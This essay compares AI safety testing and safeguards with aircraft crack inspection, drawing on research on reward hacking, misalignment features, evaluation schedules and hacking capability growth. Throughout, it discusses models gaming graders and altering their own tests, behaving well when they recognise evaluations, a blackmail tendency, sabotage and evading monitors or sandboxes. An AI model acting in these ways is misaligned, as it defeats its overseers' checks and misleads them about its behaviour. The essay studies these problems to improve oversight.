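If bad behaviour can appear late and spread quickly, developers would benefit from a signal that changes before the behaviour does. They can measure all of a model's internal activity, though it is hard to interpret.

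Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into many components, called features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared these features before and after training the model on bad advice. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model suppressed them. The feature therefore helps cause the behaviour.

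The feature sometimes exposed misalignment caused by a training procedure before a test of the model's answers did. This is the best evidence here of an internal early signal. But the researchers found the feature by studying models they had deliberately made misaligned. Developers would need it to detect faults that nobody had planted, and they would need to know how often it misses them or gives a false alarm.

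Other internal signals grow during training but have not been shown to grow before behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe measurements by Anthropic on its Claude Fable 5 model. Over training, the model internally distinguished more strongly between tasks that were easier and harder to hack. Reasoning about graders that never appeared in its written reasoning also increased. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

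The weights may provide another signal. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single main direction of change in the weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The weights move along it in a nearly straight line, so early checkpoints predict later ones. This held across eight models and seven training algorithms. The pattern looks more like a growth law than any known pattern in misbehaviour does.

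The regularity may not hold in runs with hacking. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of weight change at steps 20 and 80, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was around 0.8 in a run without hacking. In a run with hacking it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. If the direction changes when hacking begins, predictions from early checkpoints will be least reliable when developers need them.

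The comparison at step 80 also can't show whether the weights gave an early warning, because the hacking was already near its maximum by about step 50. Measuring every five steps would be a better test. The same research suggests a way to slow the growth. When Deng and colleagues allowed the weights to change only in directions taken from clean training, hacking did not take hold for at least 200 steps, and true performance held up. This resembles cold-working a fastener hole, which delays the crack but doesn't guarantee that it will never grow.

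### Long conversations and stored memory

A model with fixed weights can behave differently late in a long conversation because its answers depend on the earlier text. Some systems also store notes and retrieve them in later sessions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that risk can build up in this way while each answer looks acceptable on its own. For example, someone may divide a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, or an agent may save a false statement and later treat it as fact.

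The argument is plausible, but Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework without new measurements, and their curve of rising risk is a sketch. To turn it into a growth law, researchers would have to show that the chance of failure in each exchange rises as the session gets longer. A higher total number of failures would not show this, because failures add up even when the risk per exchange is constant. If every exchange carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 100 exchanges is about 9.5%.

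Stored memory may not get worse gradually either. One malicious entry could change an agent's behaviour the next time the agent retrieves it, however many entries the memory holds. An operator can, however, easily remove the accumulated text by ending the session or deleting the memory. For some uses, a fixed limit on session length may therefore be more practical than measuring the drift. Such a limit would be a safe-life rule, like the 4,000-flight limit on the MD-11's bearing.

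### Faults that are there from the start

Many faults in a released model resemble Surfside's misplaced steel in that they exist from the first day. There is no reason to expect them to grow as long as the weights and the use stay the same. A model may fail on a rare kind of request for months before anyone makes one. The failure then looks new, but an earlier test with the same request would probably have revealed it.

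Some of these faults enter before reinforcement learning begins. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini that had learned only by imitating worked answers, many of them from an older "teacher" model. They found traits that other models lacked, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in one highly artificial scenario, both of which came largely from the teacher.

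Removing the obvious examples often failed to remove the trait. Dropping some small sets of prompts made no difference, but replacing the teacher's answers to them with another model's did. So the fault was spread across answers that each looked harmless. Developers can't inspect such data the way mechanics inspect a fastener hole, because there may be no single bad example to find.

An inherited fault may still grow later, as the cheating from o4-mini did in Countdown-Code, which is a good reason to treat contamination as a starting defect even when the first tests show nothing. But if the fault stays constant, repeating the tests does little more than give further chances to find it, and broader tests would be more useful than more frequent ones.

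### Towards a theory of growth

Researchers have recently begun to work on the missing growth law. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers have tested it on several models and training set-ups.

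A simplified example shows how selection can make cheating more common. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts. Cheating always earns the full score, while honest attempts succeed half the time. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average score, the odds of cheating double every round. Cheating reaches 50% of attempts after about 7 rounds and 96% after about 11. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the odds rise by 11% a round, and cheating takes about 44 rounds to reach 50%.

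In this example, cheating spreads much faster on tasks that the model can't do honestly. That agrees with Countdown-Code, where some models turned to cheating after their true performance stopped improving. Cheating grows almost exponentially at first, much like a crack that doubles every 2,000 flights, then slows because few honest attempts remain to replace.

In real training, a trait can spread without earning reward if it tends to occur together with behaviour that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to this problem. The equation divides the change in a trait's average into selection, which depends on how strongly the trait is associated with reward, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next.

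The researchers followed three internal features of a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. A feature's initial link with reward showed which way selection would push the feature, but not how far, because the link could change during training. An engineer would have the same difficulty predicting a crack's length if the constants in the Paris law changed as the crack grew.

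*Physics of RL* uses a simpler model to estimate when reward-seeking takes over. In the model, reward-seeking starts out rare but works on many kinds of tasks, while each honest habit works on only a few, so more varied training favours reward-seeking. The boundary between reward-seeking winning and losing is nearly a straight line when rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. For instance, if a tendency ten times rarer needed three times as much variety to win, one a hundred times rarer would need about nine times as much. This is a prediction from a toy model, and to use it developers would first have to measure the tendency while it was still extremely rare.

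Even an accurate growth law would not determine the critical value. Engineers can calculate that value for a crack, but for an AI model it depends on what people let the model do and how well they check the results. A 1% rate of cheating on tasks may be tolerable in a coding assistant if a programmer reviews every change, but much too high in an agent that runs unattended and can alter its own tests.

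## AI evaluation schedules compared with crack inspection

AI developers schedule safety tests even though they have no growth law for the faults in the previous section. Many of these tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. Such capabilities are easier to measure than misbehaviour and tend to rise from one model to the next. AI developers have mostly used judgement to set the interval between tests, whereas an aircraft engineer would calculate it from the growth rate, the detectable size and the critical size.

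### When developers test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an unusually definite schedule. The company had to test a model comprehensively when either of these had happened since the last full round:

- its performance on relevant automated tests had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute
- six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated

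Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times as much training computation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, though Anthropic also counted better prompts and software tools as fine-tuning.

The first trigger resembles counting flights because it tracks the process that makes the capability grow. The second is closer to the calendar schedule for corrosion. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning.

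The six-month interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A better test can justify a longer interval, as better eddy-current probes do for aircraft. But an Air Force engineer normally has to demonstrate first that the new method detects smaller cracks, and Anthropic gave no figure for how much earlier its improved tests would detect a dangerous capability. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the change, accepted six months for the time being. It argued that once models come closer to being dangerous, developers should test the final version of each model before release, although this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush.

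Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

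Other developers schedule tests more by events than by the calendar. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties testing to planned releases and significant changes in capability, whereas its first version, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* uses early results to trigger further tests. For example, once a model can code well, Meta would typically test whether it could help with cyberattacks.

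The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the developers who sign it choose the points that trigger lighter tests, such as amounts of training compute or stages of development. It also asks them to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the aircraft method. In the first version, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The February 2025 version adds an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. DeepMind may test more often if faster progress makes the margin between this threshold and the critical capability too small.

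None of these rules bases its interval on a measured growth rate. Such a calculation could follow the half-life rule for aircraft, which requires two inspections while a crack grows from detectable to critical size. If a test follows each fourfold increase in effective compute, two tests cover a sixteenfold increase, so the tests would have to give reliable warning at one sixteenth of the effective compute at which the capability becomes critical.

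Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a buffer of only sixfold. Testing at every fourfold increase guarantees one test inside that buffer. Guaranteeing two would require testing at about every 2.4-fold increase, the square root of six. Anthropic admits that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish even the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It relied on rough predictions and thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

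### How fast capabilities grow

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then surpassed the earlier projections.

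Suppose tests reliably warn when a model can complete four-hour hacking tasks, and the danger begins when it can complete sixteen-hour ones. Task length doubles twice between those points, so the half-life rule sets a testing interval of one doubling. That is eight months on the first estimate and 4.7 months on the second. A developer who tested every six months would have met the rule in November but not in February.

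In December 2026 AISI reported a much sharper change on its hardest test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

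Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the reasoning behind the 29-crack test for inspectors, this shows with 95% confidence that the true success rate under those conditions was at least 78%. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is therefore better evidence of a rapid rise in ability than of what a criminal could do with the public version.

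Easier tests had already shown progress. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave the same tests to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
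| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above zero on four of the five. A developer with only the Zero Energy result would have seen no sign of its ability. The easier tests are only a rough measure, though, since the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

Some apparent jumps in AI ability come from coarse scoring. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models improve gradually under a finer score. Suppose, for example, that an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and the first failure ends the run.

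| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

A tester who recorded only complete successes in ten runs would probably see none until the chance per step was above 90%. A tester who recorded the average number of steps completed would see progress much earlier. AISI used both scores in April 2026 for an easier, 32-step simulated attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps.

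The number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks measure different things, much as crack length and residual strength do. A steady rise in steps can produce a steep rise in complete attacks, which may be what cause the harm. Finer scoring therefore makes the danger easier to anticipate, but it doesn't make the danger arrive more gradually or guarantee a good forecast. AISI had step counts from April and a measured doubling time, but Zero Energy still fell sooner than AISI expected.

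### What a clean result is worth

Crack inspectors take practical tests because a report of "no cracks" means little if nobody knows how often they miss one. AI developers have the same problem with tests for misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their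 review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

In damage-tolerance terms, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the structure would hold because it was lightly loaded, but they did not trust the inspection to show that it was sound. That argument no longer holds when the load increases, and each more capable model increases it. The US Air Force requires engineers to assume, after a clean inspection, that the part still contains a crack just below the detectable size. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a model has the worst fault its tests could have missed, which developers would first have to identify.

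When a fault appears at random, the number of tests determines how low a failure rate they can detect. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

Unlike a crack, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The 300 tests then have only a 26% chance of catching it. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would catch it. The nearest parallel in crack inspection is the Purdue bridge inspectors, who knew they were being tested.

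Better results are also hard to interpret when models may recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one evaluation because they were better trained or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Meta says that one way developers could lose control of a model is if tests consistently fail to predict how it behaves in use.

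Capability tests can miss an ability for simpler reasons, such as poor prompts or too few attempts. Anthropic found that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Similarly, an inspector using an eddy-current probe freehand can miss a small crack that an edge guide would have helped find.

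Developers could measure their detection rate as crack researchers do, by planting known faults in some models and having testers look for them without knowing which models are faulty. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers who studied o3 did something similar when they tried their method on models trained to please a particular authority. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, just as the machined cuts at rivet holes in the Purdue study may have been easier to find than natural cracks. A published detection rate with that caveat would still be more useful than a clean result with no detection rate.

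### Thresholds and safety margins

Developers describe the critical level mostly in words. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or, given only a goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Careful testers could disagree about how many systems are "many" or what counts as a substantial contribution.

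No agreed value exists because the harm depends on more than the model. For hacking, a calculation like the one for critical crack length would need to account for how strong the targets' defences are, how many people try to misuse the model and how well its safeguards work, all of which change. A level of skill that is harmless against well-maintained networks could be disastrous against neglected ones.

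Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if AI seems to be doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. This is like defining a critical crack partly by how fast it grows instead of by its size alone. That makes sense if the worry is that progress will outrun testing, but the threshold is slow to confirm because a doubling becomes visible only after progress has been fast for some time. The policy therefore lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

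Anthropic used that provision on 10 November 2026, when it told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

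Acting on a forecast is good practice, and engineers do it when they repair a crack well before it becomes critical. But the warning may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed while people argued about whether the models had crossed it, which is longer than the shortest interval between Anthropic's risk reports.

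Developers have tried several ways to add a margin. Anthropic's 2025 policy used an easier test as an early marker. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safely below the thresholds for automated research. The EU code calls for developers to include a safety margin in their criteria for acceptable risk and lets them choose its size.

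The most useful margin in these policies is the default assumption that a model has crossed a threshold unless the developer can show it is far enough below. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this, and OpenAI did much the same with an upcoming Astra model. OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and strengthened its safeguards and security controls before it had a final answer. This default places the burden of poor measurement on the developer and works without an exact critical value. It also becomes harder to apply as models improve, because the developer has to treat more of them as dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

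### Safeguards that share a weakness

Developers need safeguards to limit the damage in case tests miss a dangerous model, the equivalent of extra load paths in a structure. Anthropic's risk report describes several, including software that monitors what models do inside the company, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach.

Like neighbouring load paths in an old aircraft, AI safeguards can share weaknesses, particularly when one AI model checks another. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and other problems. Its August risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Staff could never read so many logs, so some use of AI is unavoidable. But a monitor built from the same model as the AI it checks, or trained on similar data, may have the same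 blind spots.

A second check helps less when it shares a blind spot with the first, as when inspectors repeat a method that cannot detect a hidden crack. Suppose an AI monitor and an AI code reviewer each miss 10% of sabotage attempts, including the same 8% that use a trick neither can recognise. If their other misses are independent, together they miss just over 8% of attempts, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent.

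The lugs on the MD-11's engine mount had a similar weakness in the bearing they shared. Layers of AI safeguards also share parts, including the underlying model, its training data and the people who decide what counts as suspicious. Developers could test every layer on the same planted faults and count how often all the layers miss the same fault, because separate detection rates can't show how much their misses overlap.

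Combining safeguards that work in different ways would also help. A sandbox blocks an action whatever the model's reasons, so it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising a trick. But an increase in capability can weaken several safeguards at once. A model that can break into a hardened network may also be able to break out of a sandbox and may be better at hiding its purpose from a monitor. A capable, misaligned model could also look for the weakest remaining safeguard, which a fatigue crack can't do, so redundancy probably gives less protection against such a model than the same number of layers would give against fatigue.

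### Whether methods for critical systems apply

Some engineers who work on dependability, the reliability of systems whose failure could kill people, want AI developers to use their methods. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this case in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Dependability engineers must understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely before they rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for AI built by machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and thoroughly checked.

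Other researchers doubt that anyone can yet measure the properties that matter most. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing AI companies is more advanced than the science it depends on. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good results on the companies' own tests may only show that training taught the models to game them. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even over a period of months. If she is right, there is no firm basis for a six-month interval between risk reports, or even a three-month one.

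Neither position relies on proving that the model itself is safe, but they differ over how much a guard can do. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is convincing where a simple rule can define a safe action. For instance, a model might choose the settings of a chemical plant while ordinary software rejects any temperature above a fixed limit. The approach is much less convincing for a model that writes code for its own developer, because no simple rule separates a useful change from a well-disguised harmful one. Cotra's objection is stronger in that case, and the developer still needs evidence about the model's aims that nobody knows how to collect reliably.

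Developers can also slow the growth instead of testing faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require testing and auditing, place outside evaluators within AI companies and limit the speed of development. When the essay appeared on 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

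Slower growth in AI capabilities allows longer intervals between tests, just as gentler flying allows longer intervals between aircraft inspections. In the hacking example, returning from a 4.7-month doubling time to eight months would make a six-month test interval acceptable again and give researchers time to improve the tests. It would not by itself reveal a fault that the tests cannot detect, just as lighter traffic would not have exposed the crack in the Silver Bridge. A pause in general release would do even less, because a company could keep training new models and using them internally, where Anthropic, in its own policy, expects the risk of sabotage to appear first.
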